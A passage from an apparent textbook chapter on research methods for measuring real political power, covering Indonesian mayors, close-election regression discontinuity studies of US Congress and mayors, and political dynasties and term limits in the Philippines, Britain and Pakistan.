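| Neither the mayor nor the deputy returned to office | 40% | −9.6 points* | −32.9 points* |
| Spread of votes among candidates, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.000* | −0.041* |

By the time of these measurements every district had the same formal rules for choosing a mayor, so the rules cannot explain the differences. The old mayors staying in office cannot explain them either, because voters re-elected only about 12 per cent of those mayors. In districts where Soeharto's appointee had not stayed long, later mayors who provided poor services were less likely to win re-election. Poor services reduced a mayor's chances less where the appointee had stayed longer.

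For schools and clinics, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues could also run a difference-in-differences using village censuses from 1986 to 2011. Each additional year of exposure lowered education and health services by about 0.03 standard deviations relative to their earlier level. The estimate is small, about two-thirds of the simple comparison's estimate for education and half of its estimate for health, but it is more convincing because it allows for lasting differences between districts.

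Martinez-Bravo and colleagues left out the years when Soeharto's last mayors were in office and compared the period before with the period after all their terms had ended. This avoids a common problem with reforms that reach different places at different times. A standard regression often compares places that change later with places that have already changed. If the reform's effect is still growing in the early places, the later ones appear to gain less than they did, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

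Some results in the table are weaker than others. The effect on health services rises and falls across appointment years instead of growing steadily. The decline in competition comes mostly from districts whose mayor took office in 1997, while the estimates for 1995 and 1996 are small and uncertain. The researchers report that their results hold without the 1997 districts. They also checked whether Jakarta had punished districts that kept their old mayors longer, and found that these districts received no less money.

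No district in the study replaced its mayor at once, so the study measures the effect of each additional year under an old mayor, not the total effect of keeping the old mayors. It also does not observe the deals themselves, and Martinez-Bravo and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that the extortion benefited the mayors' circle. They rely instead on many different outcomes that point the same way and on earlier fieldwork by Indonesia specialists, which together make a good case.

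### When the outcome does not change

In the last row of the table, an additional year under a Soeharto mayor changed the spread of votes among candidates by 0.000. Whether this null result means that exposure had no effect on how evenly candidates shared the vote depends on how large an effect the study could have detected.

The index is 1 minus the sum of the candidates' squared vote shares. A value of 0.62 corresponds to a race between about 2.6 equally strong candidates. The estimate has a standard error of 0.013, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.025 a year to a rise of 0.025. A fall of 0.025 would turn 2.6 equal candidates into about 2.5. If the effect is the same for each additional year, the null result therefore rules out all but minor changes. The candidates who stayed away in districts with longer exposure would probably have won few votes.

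The comparison between the 1997 and 1994 districts does not assume that every year counts equally, but it is much less precise, with a standard error of 0.046. A fall of 0.13, which would leave only about two equal candidates, is just within the margin of error, so the null result here is little evidence that outcomes stayed the same.

Before collecting data, researchers can calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a study would detect in, say, 80 per cent of repetitions. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is about 2.8 times the standard error, which gives 0.036 for the yearly estimate and 0.13 for the comparison of 1997 with 1994. Precision usually depends more on the number of places than on the number of people. The extortion figures come from 8,147 interviews with firms in only 127 districts. Because firms in the same district all had the same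 mayor, interviewing more firms in those districts would have improved the estimate only slightly.

An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher first decides how large that is. Suppose that a change of less than 0.03 a year in the Indonesian index would be trivial. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against a fall of 0.03 or more and one against a rise of 0.03 or more. Passing both at the 5 per cent level is the same as having a 90 per cent confidence interval that lies entirely between −0.03 and 0.03. The yearly estimate passes, since its interval runs from −0.021 to 0.021. Over three years of exposure the limit becomes 0.09, and the comparison of 1997 with 1994 fails because its interval, from −0.117 to 0.035, extends below −0.09. The researcher should record the limit before seeing the interval, because a limit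 chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to pass any equivalence test.

If the data are good enough and outcomes still did not change, the reform may not have been binding. Chile had already formally ended open voting in 1925, but the parties kept printing their own ballots, so anyone could still see which one a voter asked for. A study of the 1925 law might have found no effect on rural votes and wrongly concluded that landlords had found a new way to control their workers, when the old way still worked. To avoid this mistake, researchers can check the first thing the rule was supposed to change before looking at policy or wages. For a secret ballot, they would check whether an observer at the polling station could still tell how people voted. For a rule requiring human oversight of an AI system, they would check whether the overseer looks at the cases at all.

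A binding rule can also shift too little power to change outcomes. Acemoglu and Robinson mention work in which Casey Mulligan and others argue that democracies and dictatorships have similar policies because they differ little in de jure power, which leaves an elite with little to offset.

Outcomes may stay the same after a reform because the people who gained power wanted no change. If the inquilinos had gone on voting for the right after 1958, they might simply have been conservatives who had agreed with their landlords all along, or they might still have been afraid. An anonymous survey of their views, ideally from before the reform, would help to distinguish the two. Without one, researchers can compare outcomes on which the new voters clearly disagreed with the old elite with outcomes on which they did not. Only the first kind should have changed if the reform shifted power. Surveys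 cannot fully settle the question, because a group that has depended on its landlord for generations may have adopted his opinions.

Researchers sometimes conclude that the elite offset a reform only because they have ruled out other explanations, which is weak evidence if they missed any. They can also look for the elite's response. The Acemoglu-Robinson model predicts that spending on lobbying, patronage jobs or private guards will rise after the reform, and most where the elite lost most. Responses can take other forms too. When term limits barred Philippine politicians from running again, for instance, relatives often took over their seats. Much of the spending is hidden, however, and the elite don't need to spend money on a threat that everybody already believes.

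It is therefore often easier to look for places where the elite would have found it harder to offset a reform. In the basic model, the elite is less likely to prevail if it has more members, if it gains less from low wages, or if workers have better jobs to go to. If a reform changed wages in such places but not elsewhere, that would be evidence of offsetting, provided those places did not also differ in what workers wanted or how well officials enforced the law. The Indonesian study made a similar comparison, using the time each mayor had left in office.

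## Close elections and other cut-offs

Soeharto's mayors left office at different dates because of old accidents in the appointment calendar. Very close elections also decide who holds office partly by accident, and they occur wherever officials count votes honestly. A district where a party won 50.1 per cent of the vote should closely resemble one where it won 49.9 per cent, but only the first has a representative from that party. Researchers call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design.

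### The jump at the cut-off

The design needs a *running variable*, a score that every case has, and a *cut-off*, the value of the score at which the treatment changes. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell first applied it in 1960, when they compared students whose test scores had barely earned them a scholarship with students who had narrowly missed one. In a two-party election, the running variable can be the Democratic candidate's share of the vote minus the Republican's. The cut-off is then zero, and the treatment is having a Democrat in office.

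The *estimand*, the quantity that the design tries to measure, is the jump in the average outcome at the cut-off:

*τ* = lim(*x*↓0) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − lim(*x*↑0) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*],

where *Y* is the outcome and *X* the margin. The first term is the average outcome as the margin shrinks to zero from the winning side, and the second is the same from the losing side. The jump equals the effect of the treatment if the average outcome would otherwise have run smoothly through zero. The economist David Lee showed that this holds when chance plays some part in every candidate's vote, so that nobody can place themselves exactly on the winning side.

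Almost no race ends exactly at zero, so researchers estimate the two limits by fitting a line to the races on each side. They use only races with a margin of at most *h*, the *bandwidth*:

*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *bX* + *cDX* + error, for −*h* ≤ *X* ≤ *h*,

where *D* is 1 if the Democrat won and 0 otherwise. The slope is *b* on the losing side and *b* + *c* on the winning side.

Suppose that equal numbers of cities had each of these results, and that the table gives their average spending under the new mayor.

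| Democratic margin, in points | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per resident | $1,940 | $1,980 | $2,050 | $2,090 |

Cities with Democratic mayors spent $110 more on average. But spending also rises by $20 with each point of the Democratic margin, whether the Democrat won or lost, presumably because Democratic voters want more services. At a margin of zero, the line fitted to cities where the Democrat lost reaches $2,000 and the line for cities where the Democrat won reaches $2,030, so the estimated effect of electing a Democrat is $30. Comparing average spending only in cities within one point of zero would still give $70, because even those cities differ in their voters.

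A narrow bandwidth keeps the most comparable races but leaves few of them. *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects* (Eggers, Fowler and colleagues, 2015) counts 1,855 US House races between 1946 and 2010 with a margin under ten points, but only 187 with a margin under one. An estimate from the smaller group is about three times less precise. A wide bandwidth keeps more races, but the true relationship may curve over the longer range. A straight line fitted to a curve can end too high or too low at a margin of zero, which creates a false jump.

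A jump in policy at the cut-off means that policy depends on who wins the office. If there is no jump, the office may have no control over policy, or the two sides may want the same thing. They may also want different things but be unable to act on them for fear of losing voters or taxpayers. Two well-known American studies got opposite results.

### How members of the House vote

Members of the US House control their own votes. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked what guides those votes. In one theory, candidates move towards the centre to win, and a candidate in a weak position has to move further, so voters *affect* policy even when their favourite loses. In the other, voters don't believe campaign promises, so the winner does what he or she wants, and voters merely *elect* one of two fixed policies.

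To separate the two, Lee and colleagues used the advantage that the party holding a seat has at the next election. A narrow Democratic win in 1992 therefore gives the Democrats an almost random advantage in that district in 1994. If voters affect policy, a stronger party can moderate less, and the 1994 winner from either party should vote further to the left than a winner from the same party elsewhere.

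The study measured votes with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby that scores members from 0 to 100 on about twenty important votes in each Congress. It covers 915 races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48 and 52 per cent. The calculation has four steps:

1. Immediately after the close election, the Democrats who had won scored 47.6 points higher than the Republicans who had won.
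2. Democrats were 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election in seats they had narrowly won than in seats they had narrowly lost.
3. If candidates never adjust their positions, the voting scores after that next election should therefore differ by 47.6 × 0.48, or about 22.8 points.
4. The actual difference was 21.2 points.

The change in the winner's party accounts for the whole difference, leaving none to be explained by candidates moderating under pressure. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters choose between the policies candidates offer but do not influence those policies, at least in general elections. Their test does not cover primaries, where party members choose the candidates.

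In a second test, Lee and colleagues compared Democrats of unequal electoral strength. Democrats won 24.1 per cent of the seats that a Republican had narrowly taken at the previous election. Lee and colleagues matched these winners with Democrats from the safest 24.1 per cent of seats that their own party had narrowly taken, since a Democrat would probably have won those seats whichever party had held them. The Democrats who won Republican-held seats had faced much harder races, but the two groups had virtually the same voting scores.

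The estimates do not rule out a modest amount of moderation. For presidential election years the estimated remainder is −0.1, with a standard error of 2.8, so an effect of about five points is still possible, though that is small compared with the party gap of 47.6. The original figures also came from simple averages on each side of the cut-off, the method that gave $110 instead of $30 in the example. Button (2018), in *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, repeated the analysis with bandwidths chosen to balance the two kinds of error, a correction for the remaining bias, and data up to 2012, and got the same results.

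The gap of 47.6 points means that a few ballots can decide how a seat's representative votes in Congress. The comparison cannot show whether the member or the party's leaders decide those votes, because both change when the seat changes party. Each member also casts only one of 435 votes in the House, so controlling that vote gives little control over the law.

### Mayors of American cities

In *Do Political Parties Matter?* (2009), Ferreira and Gyourko applied the same design to mayors, using elections since 1950 in cities that had more than 25,000 people in 2000. They found that the party of a narrowly elected mayor made no difference to the size of city government, the division of spending among services or the crime rate.

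They also found that winning gives mayors a substantial advantage at the next election. The design could therefore detect at least one large effect in these cities, but this advantage does not show that mayors control the budget.

Ferreira and Gyourko examined three possible reasons for the missing party effect and found most support for competition among neighbouring towns. The idea comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that households move to the town whose taxes and services suit them. Residents of one town then tend to want similar things, and a mayor of either party who departs from their wishes will lose some of them to nearby towns. On this account, a mayor may well have power over the budget but gain nothing by using it differently from a rival. If this explanation is right, party should matter more in cities with few neighbours to move to.

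The null result did not hold in a later sample of larger cities. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw (2015), in *Mayoral Partisanship and the Size of Municipal Government*, pointed out that most cities in the earlier data had fewer than 75,000 people and that Boston, Chicago and Pittsburgh were missing. They assembled 980 contests between a Democrat and a Republican in 203 larger cities, including 315 decided by less than five points. Democratic mayors spent more than Republican mayors, mainly on roads, housing, libraries and interest. They raised taxes only modestly and issued substantially more debt.

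The debt helps explain how mayors can have little influence on one outcome and a good deal on another. Many states cap city taxes, but nine of the twelve with an overall limit on property tax exempt the cost of servicing debt. A researcher who looked only at tax rates could easily conclude that mayors have no power, when state law had limited taxes but left room to borrow. Dippel (2019), in *Political Parties Do Matter in U.S. Cities ... For Their Unfunded Pensions*, found something similar. City workers' pension benefits grew faster under Democratic mayors, while the payments meant to fund them fell behind.

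Comparing cities with different charters could show whether a small budget gap between Democratic and Republican mayors reflects a weak office or agreement between the parties. In "strong mayor" cities, the mayor runs the administration, while in others an appointed manager does and the mayor is close to a figurehead. If the parties want different budgets but the office is often too weak to deliver them, the gap should be larger under strong mayors. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw set out this hypothesis, but cities choose their charters, so charter type is not randomly assigned.

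The disagreement has since moved to housing, where a mayor's influence remains an open question. De Benedictis-Kessner, Jones and Warshaw (2023) used 3,248 mayoral elections in large cities and found that electing a Democrat increases multifamily housing construction. Ferreira and Gyourko (2023), in *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, used building permits since 1980 and found no effect on multifamily or single-family housing. Both teams used close elections, so their results probably differ because of the choice of cities, the housing data or the details of the estimation.

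### Four checks

Eggers and colleagues advise researchers to ask who could move a case across the cut-off, and how, before running any statistical tests. Researchers then test for signs of such manipulation and for jumps that the method itself creates.

**Density at the cut-off.** If nobody can control the result exactly, there should be about as many cases just below the cut-off as just above it. The economist Justin McCrary turned this into a formal test in 2008. Votes on bills in the US House fail it, because narrow passages outnumber narrow defeats. Leaders who count votes in advance can withdraw a motion that would lose. Bills that barely passed are therefore not comparable to bills that barely failed, and the same may be true of boardroom resolutions. The bunching also suggests that somebody controls what comes to a vote.

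In elections, a test based on Democratic margins could miss incumbents' ability to win close races, because the extra wins of Democratic and Republican incumbents could cancel out. Eggers and colleagues avoided this by recalculating each margin for the party that already held the seat.

**Balance of earlier characteristics.** Characteristics fixed before the election should not jump at the cut-off. Lee and colleagues compared about a dozen district characteristics, such as region, income and education. When they used all races, only the share of black residents differed significantly, and that difference disappeared when they left out the most lopsided results. One false positive among so many comparisons is unsurprising. They also found that voting scores from before the close election jumped by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 5.6. This is weak reassurance, because the data are compatible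 with any earlier gap between about −7 and 14 points.

**Placebo cut-offs.** The researcher repeats the analysis at margins where nothing changes hands, for example at −10 and +10, and should find no jumps there. Each placebo test should use races from only one side of zero, or the real jump will distort it. Lee and colleagues' graphs serve as an informal version, because the voting scores run smoothly at every vote share except 50 per cent. (Eggers and colleagues use the word "placebo" for tests on earlier outcomes, which belong to the previous check.)

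A real effect should not depend on a single bandwidth *h* or a single way of fitting the lines. Eggers and colleagues pooled all their races and tested whether the party that won had been more likely to hold the seat already. Within one point of the cut-off, a simple difference in averages gave a *p*-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only 2 per cent of the time. Fitting lines on each side of the cut-off within the same window gave 0.92. Past success rises with the margin even within this window, so the simple difference reflected that slope rather than a jump at the cut-off.

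### Do incumbents win too many close races?

The best-known challenge to the design comes from the same House races that Lee and colleagues used. Jason Snyder reported in 2005 that incumbents won too many of the very close ones. In 2011, Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon found that the winners of House races decided by less than half a percentage point also had more money, more experience and more favorable forecasts than the losers. If luck had decided these races, the two groups should have been similar.

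Between 1946 and 2010, Democrats won 59 races by less than half a point, and a Democrat had already held the seat in almost 60 per cent of them. Democrats lost 54 races by less than half a point, and had held the seat in only a quarter of those. The party that already held the seat won about 75 of the 113 races. If each race were a coin flip, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

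Caughey and Sekhon suggested that well-organised campaigns know when a race is tight and make extraordinary efforts to win it, though they conceded that there was still no convincing explanation. Others suspected tampering with the count or an advantage in the legal battles afterwards.

Eggers and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 20 sets of elections from ten countries, with more than 40,000 races inside a ten-point margin. They found it only in the post-war US House. It was absent from the House before 1945, American state legislatures, and Brazilian and Mexican mayoral races. None of their 96 tests outside the United States gave a *p*-value below 0.05. In the House races, the differences in money and experience were no longer significant once the study controlled for which party had held the seat, so the many imbalances amount to one, in which party previously held the seat.

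They also doubted the proposed mechanisms. An incumbent would have to know the coming result to within about a quarter of a point to produce the pattern by campaigning harder. In a 2012 survey, campaign workers misjudged their own candidate's share by 8 points on average, and even late polls missed by about 2. Recounts are a more plausible mechanism because everyone knows the margin by then. Caughey and Sekhon had found that recounts seldom reverse a result. All four reversals they identified favoured the party that already held the seat, but four races cannot account for the whole imbalance.

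The remaining explanation is chance, and how plausible that is depends on the version of the House test. Across 20 independent sets of elections, at least one would show a *p*-value below 0.05 by luck 64 per cent of the time, and at least one would show a *p*-value below 0.01 18 per cent of the time. Some versions of the House test give a *p*-value below 0.001, which would turn up among 20 sets only about 2 per cent of the time. Other versions give 0.07, which would be unremarkable. The case for using close elections in general is strong, but nobody has explained the post-war House result.

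This imbalance matters for Lee and colleagues' result, although their window was wider than the half-point in which it appears. If Democrats won close races mostly where they were already strong, all the estimates in the four steps would be somewhat too high. The error would partly cancel in the final subtraction, but it is hard to say whether the remainder would make the result too high or too low.

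Researchers who find an imbalance can control for who held the seat before, or leave out the closest races and check whether the estimate holds. If they suspect that recounts caused the imbalance, they can use the first count as the running variable. Suppose that candidates who lead on the first count take office 96 per cent of the time and those who trail do so 4 per cent of the time. Leading therefore raises the chance of holding office by 92 percentage points, and dividing the jump in the outcome by 0.92 gives the effect of the office itself. This is a *fuzzy* regression discontinuity, and it also works when a score triggers only a recommendation that the person in charge can refuse. Caughey and Sekhon themselves thought that the design, even in the House, rests on weaker assumptions than the usual alternatives.

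### Safe seats and powerful outsiders

The estimate applies only at the cut-off. In a typical election year, about 40 House races, fewer than one in ten, fell in Lee and colleagues' window. A party that wins by thirty points may govern differently, since it has less to fear from voters and often controls the other offices. The jump also includes the effect of everything else that changes with the winner. If Democratic mayors in close cities tend to be more experienced than their Republican rivals, some of the "party" effect may be due to experience.

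A more basic limit is that the design compares two holders of an office, so it can detect only power that changes hands with the office. Suppose one property developer finances both candidates for mayor, and planning decisions are the same whoever wins. A researcher would find no jump in those decisions at the cut-off, but would also find none if the mayor were powerless or the candidates agreed. Even a perfectly executed study would not reveal the developer, who is not a candidate. Haiti's understudy presidents pose the same problem, because a close race between two understudies would leave the real ruler in place.

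Even if policy does change with the winner, the person making the decisions could be the mayor, the mayor's party chief or a donor who backed only that side. Telling them apart requires cases where one of them changes and the others stay. Researchers have, however, used close elections to study political dynasties, by testing whether a term in office helps the winner's relatives win office later.

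## Tracing ruling families across generations and reforms

A family can keep power as individual members leave office, so a researcher who followed only individuals would record a change of power each time a son succeeded his father. Historians have followed planter families in the American South past the Civil War, and landed families elsewhere past land reform. Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, reports that more than half of elected congressmen and governors in the Philippines had a relative who held elected office before them. In 40 per cent of the provinces, the governor and a congressman were related.

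### Who is related to whom

Biographical directories are the best source where they exist. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, used the official directory of the US Congress to link members since 1789 to relatives who also served. About 8.7 per cent had a relative who entered Congress before them, and the Breckinridge family supplied 17 members. Estimates can depend on how complete the family links are. An earlier version of the study, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2007), used only one selected family tie per member and estimated that a longer career raised the chance of a later relative in Congress by about 70 per cent. The published version used all the ties in the directory and estimated that the chance doubled.

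Even a complete directory covers only some offices, so a member of Congress whose father ran the party at home but never sat in Congress does not count as a dynast. *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* (Van Coppenolle 2017) links British MPs elected since 1832 to one another, but not to peers in the House of Lords, where many aristocratic families held hereditary seats. Even so, almost half of the MPs at the start of the data founded or continued a dynasty.

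Where no directory exists, researchers look for people with the same surname in the same district, which works badly when surnames are common. Suppose 5 per cent of a district's residents are called Reyes, and 20 people unrelated to Mayor Reyes hold office after him. The chance that at least one of them is also called Reyes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, so researchers would probably infer a family link that doesn't exist. If only one resident in a thousand had the surname, the chance would be 2 per cent.

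The Philippines is unusually well suited to tracing families by surname. In 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, complained that thousands of people shared the same saints' names and drew up a catalogue of 61,000 surnames. Each town got its own set, and local officials gave each family head a different name. Filipinos also carry their mother's family name, and married women add their husband's, so a search can find wives and daughters' children whom the last name alone would miss. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin 2020) still puts the rate of false matches at about 5 per cent among candidates for provincial office.

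False matches distort the difference between two groups less than they distort a simple count. Suppose that 8 per cent of election winners and 2 per cent of losers have a relative in office later. If 5 per cent of the others in each group are wrongly matched to a later officeholder, the rates become 12.6 and 6.9 per cent. The gap hardly changes, but winners now seem less than twice as likely as losers to have a relative in office, when they are actually four times as likely.

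Once researchers know who is related, they can calculate the share of offices that dynasties hold. That share needs a benchmark, because children follow their parents into most occupations. Dal Bó and colleagues divided the share of people in a job whose fathers had the same job by the share of all fathers who had it. The ratio was about 24 for doctors and at least 350 for members of Congress elected in the 1990s. Inherited advantage therefore seems to matter far more in Congress than in medicine, although the ratio does not show what the advantage consists of.

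### Surnames over centuries

Individual lines of descent usually cannot be traced over several centuries, so researchers compare the average standing of whole surnames. The economic historian Gregory Clark used this method in several countries and concluded that status persists very strongly across generations. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared Florentine surnames in the tax assessment of 1427 with the same surnames in tax records from 2011. Surnames that were better off in 1427 still tended to be slightly better off in 2011.

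Other researchers dispute Clark's figures because studies that link parents directly to their children usually find much less persistence. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2026) compares surname averages with direct parent-child links in the same American sample, using scores for men's occupations. The surname averages gave higher estimates of persistence, and the estimates rose with the number of people sharing a surname.

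Averaging status across men with the same surname can raise the estimate of persistence even when the data contain no errors. Suppose that half of the variation in men's status comes from what their family passes on and half from luck, and that sons inherit 80 per cent of the family part. Comparing fathers with sons then gives a persistence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a researcher instead averages the status of ten men who share a surname and a family background, most of the luck cancels out, and the estimate rises to about 0.73.

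Both figures are right, but the lower one measures how well a father's position predicts his son's, while the higher one comes closer to measuring how slowly a whole lineage loses its standing. Surname averages therefore overstate persistence between individual fathers and sons. They can also overstate it for lineages, because a surname may mark a region or an ethnic group whose members share advantages that no single family passed on. Neither surname study shows that the families kept political power, since a lineage can stay rich long after it has lost any influence over government.

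### Separating power from talent and money

Continuity in office does not prove that office itself gave the family its advantage. Dal Bó and colleagues show the problem with a small model. A politician's success *y* depends on her political capital *k*, which includes talent, money, contacts and a known name:

*y* = *α* + *βk* + luck.

Her successor's success depends in the same way on the successor's own capital, which is

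*k*′ = *δk* + *γy*.

Here *δ* is the share of capital that the family passes on whether or not the politician holds power, and *γ* is how much holding power adds to the capital passed on. If luck plays only a small part in the politician's success, regressing the successor's success on the politician's gives a slope of about *δ* + *βγ*.

If *β* = 1 and the slope is 0.3, the family may pass on 30 per cent of its capital while office adds nothing (*δ* = 0.3, *γ* = 0), or it may pass on only what it gained through office (*δ* = 0, *γ* = 0.3). Data on more families would not distinguish between these cases.

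Dal Bó and colleagues compared members of the US House who narrowly won their first re-election with those who narrowly lost. Without this restriction to close races, 6.9 per cent of members who served one term in Congress later had a relative there, against 9.5 per cent of those who served longer. In races decided by less than 2.5 points, 3.6 per cent of losers and 8.2 per cent of winners later had a relative in Congress. That is about nine of 253 losers and 22 of 267 winners, so a few more or fewer such families would change the result noticeably.

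Some of the losers later returned to Congress, so the gap between winners and losers understates the full effect of a longer career. After correcting for this, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that serving more than one term raises the chance of a later relative in Congress by about 6 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Some other versions of the estimate are lower, at 3.6 points, but none is below the raw difference of about 2.5 points. We would expect estimates below that difference if inherited talent had produced most of it.

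A second test used the re-election rate of a member's party colleagues in the same state and year, because a bad year for the party ends some careers early regardless of the members' families. This test estimated an effect of 5.5 points, though with a standard error of 3.3. The American result is more credible because two such different methods agree.

The data also give some hints about what office adds. Members from dynasties were less likely than others to have held public office before or to represent a state other than their birth state. They were rarer where the two parties were evenly matched. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that local contacts and a known name matter more than experience or a family taste for public service, but they did not test these explanations against one another.

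*Family and Politics* (Querubin 2016) finds that candidates in the Philippines who barely won their first election were around five times more likely to have a relative in office later than those who barely lost and never served. This ratio should be larger than the one in the American study because it compares holding office with never holding it, rather than long careers with short ones. Excluding losers who later served probably raises it too, since candidates with strong families may be more likely to try again and win. Querubin attributes the effect mainly to access to public resources, which incumbents can use to help relatives who run.

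### No effect in Britain, and uneven coin flips

Van Coppenolle applied the American design to British MPs whose first re-election fell between 1837 and 1910. Many constituencies elected more than one MP, so she compared only the winner and the loser of the last seat. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in the chance that a relative later sat in the same legislature, with standard errors in brackets.

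| | US Congress (Dal Bó and colleagues) | UK House of Commons (Van Coppenolle) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one term compared with one, all races | 2.5 (0.6) | 7.8 (1.6) |
| Winners minus losers, margin under 5 points | 3.8 (1.5) | −0.1 (3.1) |
| The same, corrected for losers who returned later | 3.6 (1.6) | −0.2 (5.2) |

In Britain, the raw association was larger than in the United States, but it disappeared in close races. Van Coppenolle suggests that newcomers had little to gain from an extra term because established families already dominated politics. MPs who had several relatives in parliament were much more likely to continue a dynasty, whether they won or lost. Families may also have passed on power through other offices. MPs whose relatives had served in the cabinet were more likely to serve in it themselves, although this is only an association.

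The British estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of tenure. With a standard error of 3.1 points, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more, over twice the American estimate. In close races, the two countries differ by 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so chance could easily account for the difference. The contrast is a reason to doubt that the American effect holds everywhere, but it is weak evidence that Britain was different.

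A more general objection is that winners and losers of close elections can differ in family background. Sonnet (2020), in *Essays on Dynastic Politics and Political Participation*, studied early-career candidates in Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines and the United States. He found that the winner of a very close race was about 6 percentage points more likely than the loser to come from a family that had already held office. He calculates that an imbalance of this size could cut the main estimate to a quarter of its size in 9 to 40 per cent of the close-election papers he reviewed, assuming that family background affects the outcomes in those papers as much as it affects winning.

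Incumbency cannot explain the gap, because Sonnet compared only first-time candidates or, in the United States, members seeking their first re-election. Dynasts may have better-known names, more money or stronger ties to their party, and any of these could help them win a close race. The gap ranges from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the method.

The objection is less damaging to the American study than it sounds. Dal Bó and colleagues left out members who already had a relative in Congress, so those dynasts cannot have affected their main result. Winners could still be more likely to have connections that the directory omits, such as a father in the state legislature. But if these connections were 6 points more common among winners, they would have to raise the chance of a later relative in Congress by 78 points to produce the whole 4.7-point gap. That is implausible, since having an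 earlier relative in Congress raises the chance by only 7.6 points. The Philippine result may be more vulnerable, because 29 per cent of candidates in Sonnet's Philippine data were dynasts, compared with 8 per cent in the United States.

### Term limits in the Philippines

If holding office helps a politician's relatives get elected, a rule that forces individuals out may leave their families in power. The Philippine constitution of 1987, adopted after the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fell, limited congressmen, governors and local officials to three consecutive three-year terms. It also required the state to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined by law", but Congress, where dynasties held many of the seats, had not passed a definition 23 years later.

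Philippine term limits first forced congressmen out in 1998, when relatives replaced 36 of the 83 who could not run again. The Marcos family adapted in the same way. By 2007 Ferdinand Marcos's son had served three terms as governor of Ilocos Norte, and his daughter had served three representing the province in Congress. The son then took his sister's seat, and a cousin became governor.

To measure the effect of term limits, Querubin compared incumbents in their third term with incumbents in their second, before and after 1987. Only third-term incumbents after 1987 faced a limit. He then checked whether the incumbent, or anyone in the family, held power in the next term. The limits reduced individuals' chances of keeping the same office, but the estimated effect fell by almost half when he counted relatives who took over that office. When he also counted moves between Congress, the Senate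 and the governorships, the effect on congressmen's families was more than 80 per cent smaller than the effect on individuals, and the effect on governors' families was close to zero. Neither family effect was statistically significant.

This null result is more convincing because two features of the data should have made term limits look more effective than they were. First, strong challengers seem to have waited for the seat to fall vacant, so the incumbents who reached a third term after 1987 were weaker than those before and would have lost more often anyway. Second, Querubin had no data on mayors, so he counted a congressman who became a mayor as having lost power. However, in one alternative comparison, the limits significantly reduced the persistence of congressmen's families. That version is less reliable because its comparison group includes first-term incumbents, but it leaves the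 result for Congress less certain than the one for governors.

Term limits also changed who held office without changing which family held it. Between 1988 and 2010, the share of Philippine towns with a woman as mayor rose from 9 to 21 per cent, with a jump in 1998. Labonne and colleagues compared towns whose mayor had just reached the limit with other towns, before and after. Women were 10.5 percentage points more likely to win when the mayor had to leave. The estimated increase came entirely from relatives of earlier mayors, nearly all of them relatives of the outgoing one.

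Female relatives were also three times as likely as male ones to serve a single term and then step aside so that the former mayor could run again. Filipinos call these stand-ins "benchwarmers". In Congress, Antonio Cuenco of Cebu City reached his term limit in 1998, his wife Nancy held the seat until 2001, and he then returned for another nine years.

Two reforms in Pakistan suggest that a reform's effect on ruling families depends on the type of rule it changes. Before the 2002 elections, General Musharraf's military government required candidates to have a minimum level of education and added seats to the legislatures. Sonnet, Ali Cheema and Farooq Naseer found that relatives often won the seats of incumbents whom the education rule had disqualified. But an additional seat in a district lowered by about 9 percentage points the chance that a dynast won any given seat there. Families kept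 about as many seats as before but won few of the new ones. The researchers suggest that a family badly wants one member in office and gains much less from a second. Disqualifying an incumbent threatens that one place, so the family has good reason to find a replacement.

### Whether the family sets policy

A record of relatives in office does not show who made the decisions. Nancy Cuenco may have voted as her husband told her or made up her own mind. Van Coppenolle cites an earlier study by Labonne and colleagues that found female dynastic mayors in the Philippines did not behave differently from male ones. This could be because wives took orders from their husbands, but also because couples agreed or because mayors had little choice in what they did.

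The family as a whole may also have less power than its seats suggest, since a party or a donor could choose its candidates for fifty years because they are reliable and easy to recognise. A count of dynasties would also miss anyone who, like Cosimo, governs mainly through other people's offices. The study of Indonesia's old mayors came closer to measuring power because it also recorded what happened to schools, clinics and illegal fees.

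Querubin argues that term limits failed because they did not change the dynasties' control of land, state resources, jobs and violence. A family that controls these can govern a province through almost any office-holder, including one with a different surname.

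## Who collects the revenue and who can use force

In September 2017 an armed group called the NDC-R controlled 108 villages in eastern Congo and taxed 38,480 adults. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018) describes how the group's officials took a census of each village and collected a monthly poll tax. They also charged businesses a tenth of their turnover, a rate they set to compete with the Congolese government's. The group had its own legal system, logo and anthem, but no law gave it the right to govern.

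People govern in practice, whatever the law says, if they can raise money, spend it without permission, punish others and expect obedience. Researchers can look for evidence of each ability, but each kind of evidence also has an innocent explanation.

| Ability | What researchers ask or record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing | Whom do residents pay regularly, and how much? | The collector passes the money on to someone else |
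| Spending | Who keeps the money and decides what to do with it? | The spender follows a budget that someone else set |
| Punishing | Who acts after a theft, and what happens to people who refuse to pay? | A robber passing through also uses force |
| Being obeyed | Who settles disputes, and do both sides accept the result? | People trust a mediator who has no power over them |

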